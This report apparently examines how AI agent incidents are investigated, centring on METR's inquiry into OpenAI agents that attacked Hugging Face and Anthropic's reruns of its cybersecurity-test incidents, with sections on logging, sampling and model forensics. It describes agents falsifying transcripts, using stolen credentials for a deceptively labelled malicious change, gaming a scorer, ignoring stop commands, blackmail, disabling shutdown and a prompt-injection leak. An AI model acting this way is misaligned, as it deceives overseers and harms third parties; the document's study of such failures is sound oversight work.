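The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished, but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct these times. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments.

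METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, although the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together and the method works best where there are many of them. The uncertainty affects at least one part of the account of the incident. Three agents seem to have falsified transcript entries before the agent whose technique later spread did, but METR cannot rule out that its estimated times are wrong.

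A dormant protocol would have closed this gap only if it had led OpenAI to keep usable times for every action beforehand. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions to help METR check its method, so at least some of the information still existed. The difficulty was apparently recovering it for over a thousand long transcripts.

There is also a gap in the messages from before 6 July. After the outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh version of the system on which the agents had built their earlier message board, and it told METR that this had erased all the messages. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old system's storage when it took the system offline. Both statements could be true if the new system started empty and the old data survives elsewhere. Either way, the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and no message board activity between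 26 June and 6 July.

A preservation rule could have prevented this if it covered security problems that did not yet look like AI incidents. The staff who rebuilt the system in July were trying to repair an outage and close a security hole. They had no particular reason to think anyone would want to study the messages.

The investigators also could not explain why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they did not have time to examine how each transcript ended. It is therefore unclear whether the agents would have fooled the scorer if they had kept going. Records of why each run ended might have explained why the agents stopped, and a prepared list of standard requests could have included those records.

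### Three people and their AI assistants

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them all in six days. The investigators relied on case-finding, a systematic search of the records for every instance of a given behaviour, and left most of the reading to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

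At first, safeguards meant to stop people using the model for hacking interfered with the analysis of a hacking incident. OpenAI then gave the investigators access without those safeguards and, at their request, raised their processing limit tenfold over the three visits. These obstacles would have been the easiest to remove in advance, because OpenAI only had to change the permissions on an account.

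With faster software, the investigation was limited by how quickly people could read the results. METR ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts but had little time to read the results of three, which covered the agents' joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. A standby list of trained investigators would have helped more here than a higher token limit.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was a more serious problem because the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a label that made it look harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because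 other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The software produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. METR did not catch the analysts lying, but it is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

A dormant protocol could name a different model for this work and have researchers test it on older incidents first. OpenAI might not want a competitor's model to read its raw transcripts, but it could run an openly available model on its own machines. Hugging Face had used open models to reconstruct the attack from its side, according to OpenAI's 21 July disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). An open model might be a weaker analyst, and investigators would have to weigh that against the conflict of interest.

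### Where improvisation worked

The investigators began work within hours of the agreement, while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who were still working out what had happened. The investigators' findings also informed OpenAI's report. A more elaborate plan could easily have slowed this down, for instance by requiring new approvals before anyone entered the building.

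OpenAI also extended the investigators' visits and gave them four times as many transcripts as it had first offered. It used a larger sample of its own to confirm that its original selection had missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this level of detail, and Platformer describes the outside access as an additional voluntary step.

The loose arrangement also let METR change its methods. Its early searches for deception missed the falsified transcripts, but the investigators came across examples on the third visit and added a search for that behaviour. A protocol that fixed every search in advance might have missed the falsification, so a good one would allow new searches and require investigators to label them as additions.

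All of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A less cooperative company could have ended the investigation on 31 July as originally planned. The public report would then have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and written by people who could not yet tell how much was missing. The main value of a prior agreement would be to guarantee the later visits that OpenAI chose to offer. OpenAI was also free to negotiate the terms on which it could redact the report, which is a separate problem.

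### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day, and METR had not seen it beforehand. It covers a longer period, from the first file that agents left on the internal system in April to the containment work in late July. It also addresses training, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed their surroundings for things they were not supposed to use and shared data with other agents without permission. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. For example, one agent was rewarded for copying a piece of software that it was supposed to recreate without seeing the original.

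The impossible tasks made matters worse. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

This is a plausible account of the causes, but only OpenAI has examined the training evidence behind it. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, while METR's agreement did not let it examine this part. The evidence is also mostly trends and examples. OpenAI describes no experiment in which it trained a similar model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A dormant protocol could have included such an experiment in its root-cause analysis, although training another large model would be expensive.

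OpenAI's report is less informative on other points. Forlini notes that it omits the prompt the researchers gave the agents and, unlike the post-mortem Hugging Face had published in July, contains no code. METR summarises the instructions but does not reproduce them, so readers still lack a full answer to the second of the seven agreed questions.

The two reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly looking for information about the scorer. In a shorter summary published the same day, OpenAI comes closer to METR's version, acknowledging that most agents already had the correct answer.

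A more awkward difference concerns the records themselves. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two may be describing different logs, but neither report explains this. This matters because investigators of the next incident will want to know which records they can trust. A dormant protocol could have set aside a day for both teams to compare their factual claims before publication. OpenAI had already read several drafts of METR's report, so this would only have given METR the same opportunity.

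## Which records must exist before an incident happens?

A prepared analysis can only be run if the data it needs was recorded. In February 2026 an AI agent deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, despite an explicit instruction not to act, and ignored commands to stop. The most common explanation is context compaction, in which software shortens the agent's working text to fit a size limit and can lose an instruction. AI Investigations points out that this is the user's reconstruction, which nobody else has examined. To test it, an investigator would need the exact text the agent was working from just before the deletions.

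The site has files on two other agent incidents and found no published investigation of any of the three. In such cases, the evidence was never captured, is held by one company, or is limited to whatever the user happened to keep. OpenAI's records of the attack on Hugging Face were good by comparison, even though they lacked a time for each action.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that would reveal them. It borrows this approach from aviation, where investigators trace a crash from the pilot's mistake back to supervision and company policy.

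| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, human feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, logs of changes |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty or overly powerful tool, missing or malicious information | User prompts, outside text the agent read, details of its tools |
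| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action | Chain of thought, responses and actions |

Records of the agent's chain of thought, its actions and when they occurred help in investigating all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent does, without claiming that it thinks as people do.

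Without a change log that dates every change to a model, nobody can test whether a combination of changes caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and even OpenAI could only suggest that the combination was to blame.

The EchoLeak case shows what investigators lose without the chain of thought. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, and public notices describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These explanations call for different repairs,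 so outsiders also cannot judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

The framework fits the incidents of 2026 less well. AI Investigations criticises it for not covering agents that pursue a goal against their instructions. "Error" is also an odd word for what OpenAI's agents did, since they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Investigators need much the same records for these incidents, but the chain of thought matters more. Penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, so investigators also need to know whether the developer's training graded the chain of thought.

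Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should give the exact version of the model and the system around it, basic details of each tool, and logs with personal information removed. It should also include settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, technical documentation, and a log of changes to the training and scaffolding. For each tool, it should also record any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. A transcript may not contain all of this. If an agent works through a web browser, for example, its screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data policy in an earlier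 session.

### One incident, three sets of evidence

Records only help people who can get them. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, a developer has white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. A company that uses someone else's model usually has grey-box access, which includes logs, prompts and tool calls. An outside regulator often has only black-box access, which is limited to inputs, outputs and timing. In practice, an investigator might have only part of one of these levels, such as the weights but not the training data.

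Their example of the financial firm ends with the assistant making an unauthorised transaction. The three parties that investigate reach different conclusions.

| Investigator | What it can collect | What it finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer (white-box) | Weights, fine-tuning data (examples used to adapt the model after its main training) and training settings, as well as records of use | A link between the behaviour and poisoned fine-tuning examples | High |
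| The financial firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, customer histories, the assistant's reference database, tool calls and permission checks | The suspect database entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the permission checks ran as configured | Medium |
| The regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs, version labels and whatever the firm hands over | The assistant steered clients systematically, but the cause could lie in the model or in its inputs | Low |

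After saving its transcripts, the regulator learns that the developer has updated the model, so it can no longer test the version that did the harm. It has to experiment on a surrogate, a model that imitates the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. They describe this as a missing tool. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not define this kind of attestation.

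Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the example and put the cause in the training data, so the developer holds the strongest evidence. If a corrupted database entry had been to blame, the firm would probably have held the best evidence. The high confidence rating also looks generous, since they describe the methods for tracing behaviour to training examples as often approximate and difficult to reproduce independently. The poisoned training data was the developer's own, and a protocol that relied on the developer alone would have no check on its account. The firm's records therefore matter even though they explain less.

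### What to collect first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's order of volatility has nine layers. The first four are the memory of the AI chips, the full text given to the model, traffic between the agent and its tools, and the memory of the host computer. Much of this can vanish as soon as the model has answered. The next three are the logs, the reference database, and the agent's saved actions and memory, which last as long as the operator's settings allow. The database also keeps changing, so a copy shows it at only one moment. The last two are the weights and the training data.

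A firm that holds only logs and prompts should save those before it negotiates over the weights, even if the weights would explain more. It should still send the developer its request about the weights early, because the developer may update the model in the meantime.

The most perishable layers of evidence, however, require preparation before the incident. Nobody can retrieve the text given to a model if it wasn't logged, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery from chip memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. They also point out that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the people first affected to obtain.

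Containment can destroy evidence. In July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled machines it knew its agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. This was sensible for security, but reinstalling a machine erases its contents unless someone copies them first.

OpenAI's handling of another set of files shows the benefit of copying files before removing them. Agents had stored material in an account on an outside company's service, and OpenAI preserved it and removed it from public view. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had only deleted the files, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

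### A minimum dataset

AI Investigations notes that no standard exists for preserving the state of an agent's session. The table lists a proposed minimum, drawn from Ezell and colleagues, Dehghantanha and Homayoun, and the monitoring guidelines of Sidhu and colleagues.

| Record | What investigators can do with it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and the software around it | Run the same system again, and group incidents that share a version | Until the next update, unless the log of each run includes it |
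| System and user prompts, with any retrieved text | Check whether instructions were unclear, missing or malicious | Usually lost once the model has answered, unless someone logs them |
| Raw transcripts, with the chain of thought | Search for every instance of a behaviour and see how it developed | As long as company policy allows, which may be years, 30 days or no time at all |
| Time of each action | Establish what happened first, and match records from different organisations | Lost unless the system records it as the agent acts; later estimates contain errors |
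| Tool calls, with results and errors | Compare what the agent did with what it reported doing | Lost in transit unless logged, and the tool's own state keeps changing |
| Permissions and credentials | Separate what the agent was allowed to do from what it did without permission | Until someone changes them, so every change needs a dated entry |
| Safeguard settings | Find out which filters and monitors were on, and whether they should have stopped the agent | Until someone changes them, so every change needs a dated entry |
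| Tamper-evident storage for all these logs | Detect whether anyone has altered them | Protects only records that enter it, so it must be in place beforehand |
| A preserved copy of the model | Rerun the model under different conditions and examine its internal workings | Indefinitely, if the developer keeps it |

The list leaves out chip memory because nobody can yet recover it reliably, and training data because the developer usually holds it already. Investigators might still need the training data, and the change log would help them work out which parts to ask for.

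Many developers seem to have some of these records. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 companies and found that many mention logging. Only about half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, although the companies may do more than they publish.

An incident can also involve records from several organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging system and that deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, adapt it to their circumstances. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software coordinating them would keep the records consistent. The document also recommends recording the plans that an agent considered and rejected, because after an incident they might show that the agent had thought of a permitted course of action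 and decided against it.

The preserved model is probably the most sensitive item in the table. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It moved the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points, to restricted storage. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had since found. A current inventory of checkpoints would help a company find every copy it needs to secure or study.

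Earlier checkpoints are also worth keeping, because researchers could run them to find out when in training the behaviour first appeared. To reproduce the incident, they would also need the scaffolding, the settings and working versions of the tools, because the weights alone do not recreate its conditions. Even with all of these, a model may respond differently each time, so one failure to reproduce the behaviour proves little.

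### What reporting forms and public databases leave out

Existing reporting forms cover far less. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, of which only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, the date of the incident and the steps to reproduce it are optional. The framework has no field for transcripts or the times of an agent's actions, though a reporter could upload them as supporting material.

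These gaps partly reflect how the OECD built the form. Its staff collected 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. The Monitor finds its cases in news reports, which rarely include an agent's logs. The form also has to work for anyone who wants to report an incident, including people who could never obtain a transcript.

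Sidhu and colleagues report that other forms request somewhat more technical detail. The European Commission's template requests software versions and separate dates for the start, end and detection of an incident, and leaves the root cause for a final report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, also asks for documents that describe the model and its data. Sidhu and colleagues' own template requires the model's name and version and lets reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, but it has no field for transcripts either.

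Public incident databases contain little information about causes. The AI Incident Database attributes one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a problem with the data the system learned from. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records might have shown whether the developer's instructions to human raters were at fault. They also describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. A database could give both accidents the same labels for harm and technical cause, even though they would need different fixes.

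Better reporting forms would help only if companies filled them in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that independent databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. The paper contrasts this with a directory of American dam safety incidents, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

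The databases are still useful for spotting patterns and finding cases to study. They could help investigators more if the form also asked whether transcripts exist, who holds them and when they are due for deletion. This would reveal no private information and might prompt a company to stop a deletion.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Complete logs can contain private conversations, account details and browsing histories. Collecting less of this data protects users but makes incidents harder to trace, as Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge. Removing names only partly protects users, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

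This objection is weaker for the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which all arose in tests. No customer was using those agents, so the organisations could keep the transcripts for years without storing customer conversations. They would still have to protect any data the agents had taken from outsiders.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs of ordinary use for a limited period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They recommend longer periods for riskier work, such as helping people make financial decisions. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies.

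A short default retention period works only if someone notices the incident before the records are deleted. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and a 30-day limit on its test records would have erased the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some customers agreements under which they normally store nothing. A dormant protocol can do little in those cases, which is a good argument for restricting who qualifies for these agreements.

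Storage costs are a weaker objection, at least for text. A transcript of ten million tokens takes up about 40 megabytes, so 1,300 of them, roughly the number METR studied, would fit on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, needs about two terabytes. Keeping every customer's sessions, or frequent copies of whole computer systems, would cost much more. But missing records can also create work for investigators. METR had to estimate when actions happened, although logging the times from the start would have added only a few characters per action.

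Companies also worry that transcripts will reveal how they train their models. This is mainly a reason to control who reads the records and what those readers publish. OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could work at the company's offices or query the model through a specially built connection. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposed system for recording agents' work, would let a company remove secrets from a record before sharing it, with a signed statement that it had done so.

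Liability may be a harder problem, because a company's complete records can be used as evidence against it. Ezell and colleagues think that legal uncertainty discourages detailed documentation, and a technical standard would not change that.

An agent that can write to its own logs can falsify them, so investigators need at least one record that it cannot change. Most agents keep a simple log file without much protection, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which recommends storage that accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems with several agents, requires recording outside the agents' influence and uses the same sealed record for live monitoring and later investigation.

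## Which studies of a misbehaving model can be designed in advance?

Even with good records, investigators have to decide what to look for in them. Four kinds of study would cover most of the questions that METR listed in July 2026.

| METR's question | Study that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards? | Reconstruction of events |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop, and did they collude? | Reconstruction of events |
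| Did they try to deceive people, and do similar incidents exist? | Case-finding |
| Would they have done worse in other circumstances? | Reenactment |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Study of training causes |
| Would the planned remedy deal with the root cause? | Study of training causes, then reenactment of the repaired model |

According to The Decoder, METR also says it would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interview staff, and search the training data with classifiers, which here are AI models that answer a fixed question about each record. For a deeper inquiry, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

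Anyone could copy these requests into a protocol today. A study design must also specify how many records to examine and what result would count as an answer.

### Reconstructing what happened

A reconstruction needs at least two sets of records made by different systems. In the Hugging Face case these were the agents' transcripts and the message board. Investigators match entries across the sets and arrange them in a timeline. The main danger is treating the surviving records as complete, so the timeline should include an estimate of how much is missing.

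METR produced such an estimate on its third visit to OpenAI. It randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, that the agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, and had an AI analyst search every transcript for the action that created each one. The analyst traced 93 messages to the exact action and six more only to an agent, usually because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had wiped that part. It could not identify the author of the remaining message.

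A percentage from a sample of 100 can differ from the true figure by chance. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure at least 95 times in 100. For 93 out of 100, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is 86% to 97%. For 99 out of 100, which counts every message with a known author, it is 94.5% to just under 100%.

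METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The second has separate support, because METR used the timing of the resets to estimate that they erased 3–4% of the agents' activity.

An earlier check shows how imprecise a small sample can be. On the second visit, METR also tried to identify who wrote each of 100 random messages, but only 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and it succeeded for three of those. That gives an interval of 4% to 48% for the share of attack messages that can be traced. OpenAI then started from 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and identified who wrote 25% of them, which narrows the interval to roughly 20–30%. A protocol should therefore set the number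 of relevant messages, since the total can be misleading.

OpenAI also searched harder for whoever wrote METR's original 15 messages and found six authors instead of three. The analyst had overlooked authors who were in the transcripts, an error that no confidence interval covers. Investigators could measure how often this happens by giving the analyst some messages whose authors they already know.

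The interval also doesn't cover messages posted outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents sent through its internal software repository, but agents also passed files to one another on outside services. A sample from the board would miss those files, so the protocol would have to require a separate search for other channels, like the one METR eventually carried out.

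Sample sizes are easy to set in advance. With 400 messages and the same 93% success rate, the confidence interval would shrink to about 90–95%. An AI analyst does most of the tracing, so the larger sample would mainly require more computing time and some extra checking.

### Searching for every case

Case-finding starts with a definition of the behaviour and a list of every place where relevant records might be. A filter that takes little compute narrows down the records, a classifier flags likely cases among those that remain, and people check the flagged cases. The result is a count and the cases themselves. The main error is missing cases, which can happen at any of these stages.

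Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a fast search of this kind. Staff began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the incidents.

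According to Anthropic's September assessment, the fourth incident went undetected because the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. A better classifier would not have helped, because it would have been run on the same incomplete collection.

A standing inventory of tests that can reach the internet would probably have failed too, because Anthropic and its testing partner both believed these tests were offline. The second search avoided this problem by looking for signs of actual internet access, such as public network addresses, across some 481 million transcripts. These included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. This filter passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again.

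Finding the four again is only limited evidence that the search catches most cases. A search that catches only half of all cases would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. A protocol could require a harder test, in which someone hides 60 invented cases among the records. If the search finds all 60, investigators can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of cases like them. The invented cases would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange for a behaviour nobody has seen.

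#### What a search with no hits can prove

When investigators cannot search every transcript, they may read a random sample and find no instance of the behaviour they are looking for. If the behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of transcripts, the chance of finding no instance in *n* random transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible given the sample.

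| Random transcripts read, with no hits | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a search finds no instances of a behavior, dividing three by the number of transcripts gives a rough upper bound on the behavior's rate. On its first visit, METR ran several searches on only 10 to 30 transcripts. Finding nothing in 30 would still have been consistent with a rate near 10%, and bounding the rate at 1% takes about 300 transcripts.

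In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts in METR's final collection were falsified. A random sample of 30 from that collection would miss all of them about 11% of the time, and a random sample of ten would miss all of them nearly half the time.

The table also assumes that the classifier detects every case in the sample. If it detects only half, finding none in 300 transcripts puts the upper bound on the rate at 2% instead of 1%. The sample must be random as well, because 300 transcripts from one batch of tests are weak evidence of the rate in other batches.

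Random sampling is close to useless for studying very rare behaviour. At the rate Anthropic found in July, investigators would have to read about 70,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one case. Spot checks of discarded transcripts have the same weakness. If investigators read 300 of the transcripts that Anthropic's filter discarded and found nothing, there could still be more than four million missed cases among the other 472 million. Hidden test cases are a better way to check the filter.

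Definitions also need to be settled early. Using a classifier, METR found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Neither figure is wrong, but a company would have reason to prefer the lower one and a critic the higher one. A written definition with a dozen borderline examples would remove most of that choice.

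### Reenacting the incident

A reenactment needs the model, the saved transcript and some imitation of the tools and systems the model was using. Researchers run each variation of the reenactment many times and compare how often the model misbehaves. UK AISI gives an example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If an AI deletes important messages less often when told that humans are watching, its decisions are probably sensitive to what humans would think.

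Anthropic's incidents are the best published test of the method because the company had already described them as closer to operational failures. In July, the company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

For the September assessment, researchers edited the transcripts and restarted the models. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside systems.

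| Model | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing malicious software | Stronger signs that the systems were real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
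| Claude Opus 4.7, on finding a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | A record showing a business several years old | Little change: it acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23% of reruns, nearly always only reading data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never acted |
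| Internal research model, at the point where it had originally stopped | Nothing | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model, after its assigned target had shut down | Permission to give up without penalty | It gave up every time, within four turns |

Opus 4.7's reasoning showed that it knew the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission. A study that varied only how real the target looked would have found no effect and might have concluded that nothing could stop the model. Permission turned out to matter much more. A standard set of conditions should therefore vary permission and the realism of the target separately. It should also include a working way to quit, because in the fourth incident an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work.

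Rerunning the internal research model also suggested that the most reassuring observation from July, that the model stopped in the original run, appears to have been largely luck. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping can still add up over many actions. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are linked, it might never stop. A single transcript is not enough to tell which is the case.

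Two further experiments suggest why Mythos 5 kept going. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident separately, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so during the task.

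The other experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, and 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

Some of the evidence for the September diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness was already in the July post. It reports that Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real, and then reasoned its way out of that concern. A more sceptical reading of the transcript might have raised doubts, but the reruns provided measurements to test them.

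Other parts of the July account have not changed. Anthropic finds no sign that the models coordinated, hid evidence or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task, and it believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The September findings also come from Anthropic itself, and METR's review may lead to further revisions.

#### Where a reenactment can mislead

When researchers restart a model halfway through a transcript, it inherits everything up to that point, including earlier misbehaviour that it may continue. The choice of restart point can greatly affect the result. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every rerun from the decision point in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never declined at the one in the internal research model's transcript. Anthropic notes that repeated runs from the same point resemble one another, so adding more of them contributes little. Testing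 more restart points is usually a better use of the same effort.

A study built from scratch has no inherited history. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. If each figure is based on 150 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 75–88%, 24–39% and 26–41%. Mythos 5 clearly did worse than the other two, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to rank them.

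In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic makes the related point on its Alignment Science Blog that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that a simulated deployment is never a perfect copy of a real one. A more realistic simulation would help, but it is hard to build one that would fool a capable model, and letting the model act on real systems is unacceptable.

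Researchers can also interrupt the rerun and ask the model what it thinks it is doing. The answers depend heavily on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under ordinary questioning and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Fixing the wording in advance would at least stop investigators from trying phrasings until they get the answer they expect.

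Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained some sign that they were real. The translations can include made-up content, so Anthropic treats the result as weak support. Somewhat surprisingly after July, Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The reruns have the advantage of not depending on the model's statements about itself.

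### Misalignment or a mistake?

Knowing which conditions change a behaviour does not fully explain it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls the search for the explanation "model forensics". It counts a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a mistake if it did not. The distinction affects the remedy, because a simple filter on dangerous commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to evade its overseers will evade the filter too.

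The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They appeared confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and they stopped doing this when researchers made the priority clear. In another, Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to think about its own goals, so the instruction does not explain all of the blackmail.

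The ten cases were picked to make the point, so they are weak evidence of how often the innocent explanation is correct. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from a fairly innocent explanation to a worse one. A protocol should require evidence for either kind of explanation.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, proposes a two-step procedure. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the model's environment to test them. Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, so the paper relies on agreement between separate experiments. It tests the procedure in six environments where models misbehave.

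One of the six involves the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked it to make a small change to some software, but a large number of existing errors blocked the change. In 13% of runs the model found a way round the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. The researchers then tested what each explanation predicted:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. It did.
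- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say that someone else in the same position ought to leave the errors alone. It never did.
- If it knew it was misbehaving, it should prefer a narrow review that would not reveal the shortcut. It showed no such preference.

They conclude that the model was lazy, and they find no substantial evidence that it was misaligned. They are cautious about ruling out misalignment because the model might have recognised the test or failed to see that a narrow review would help it.

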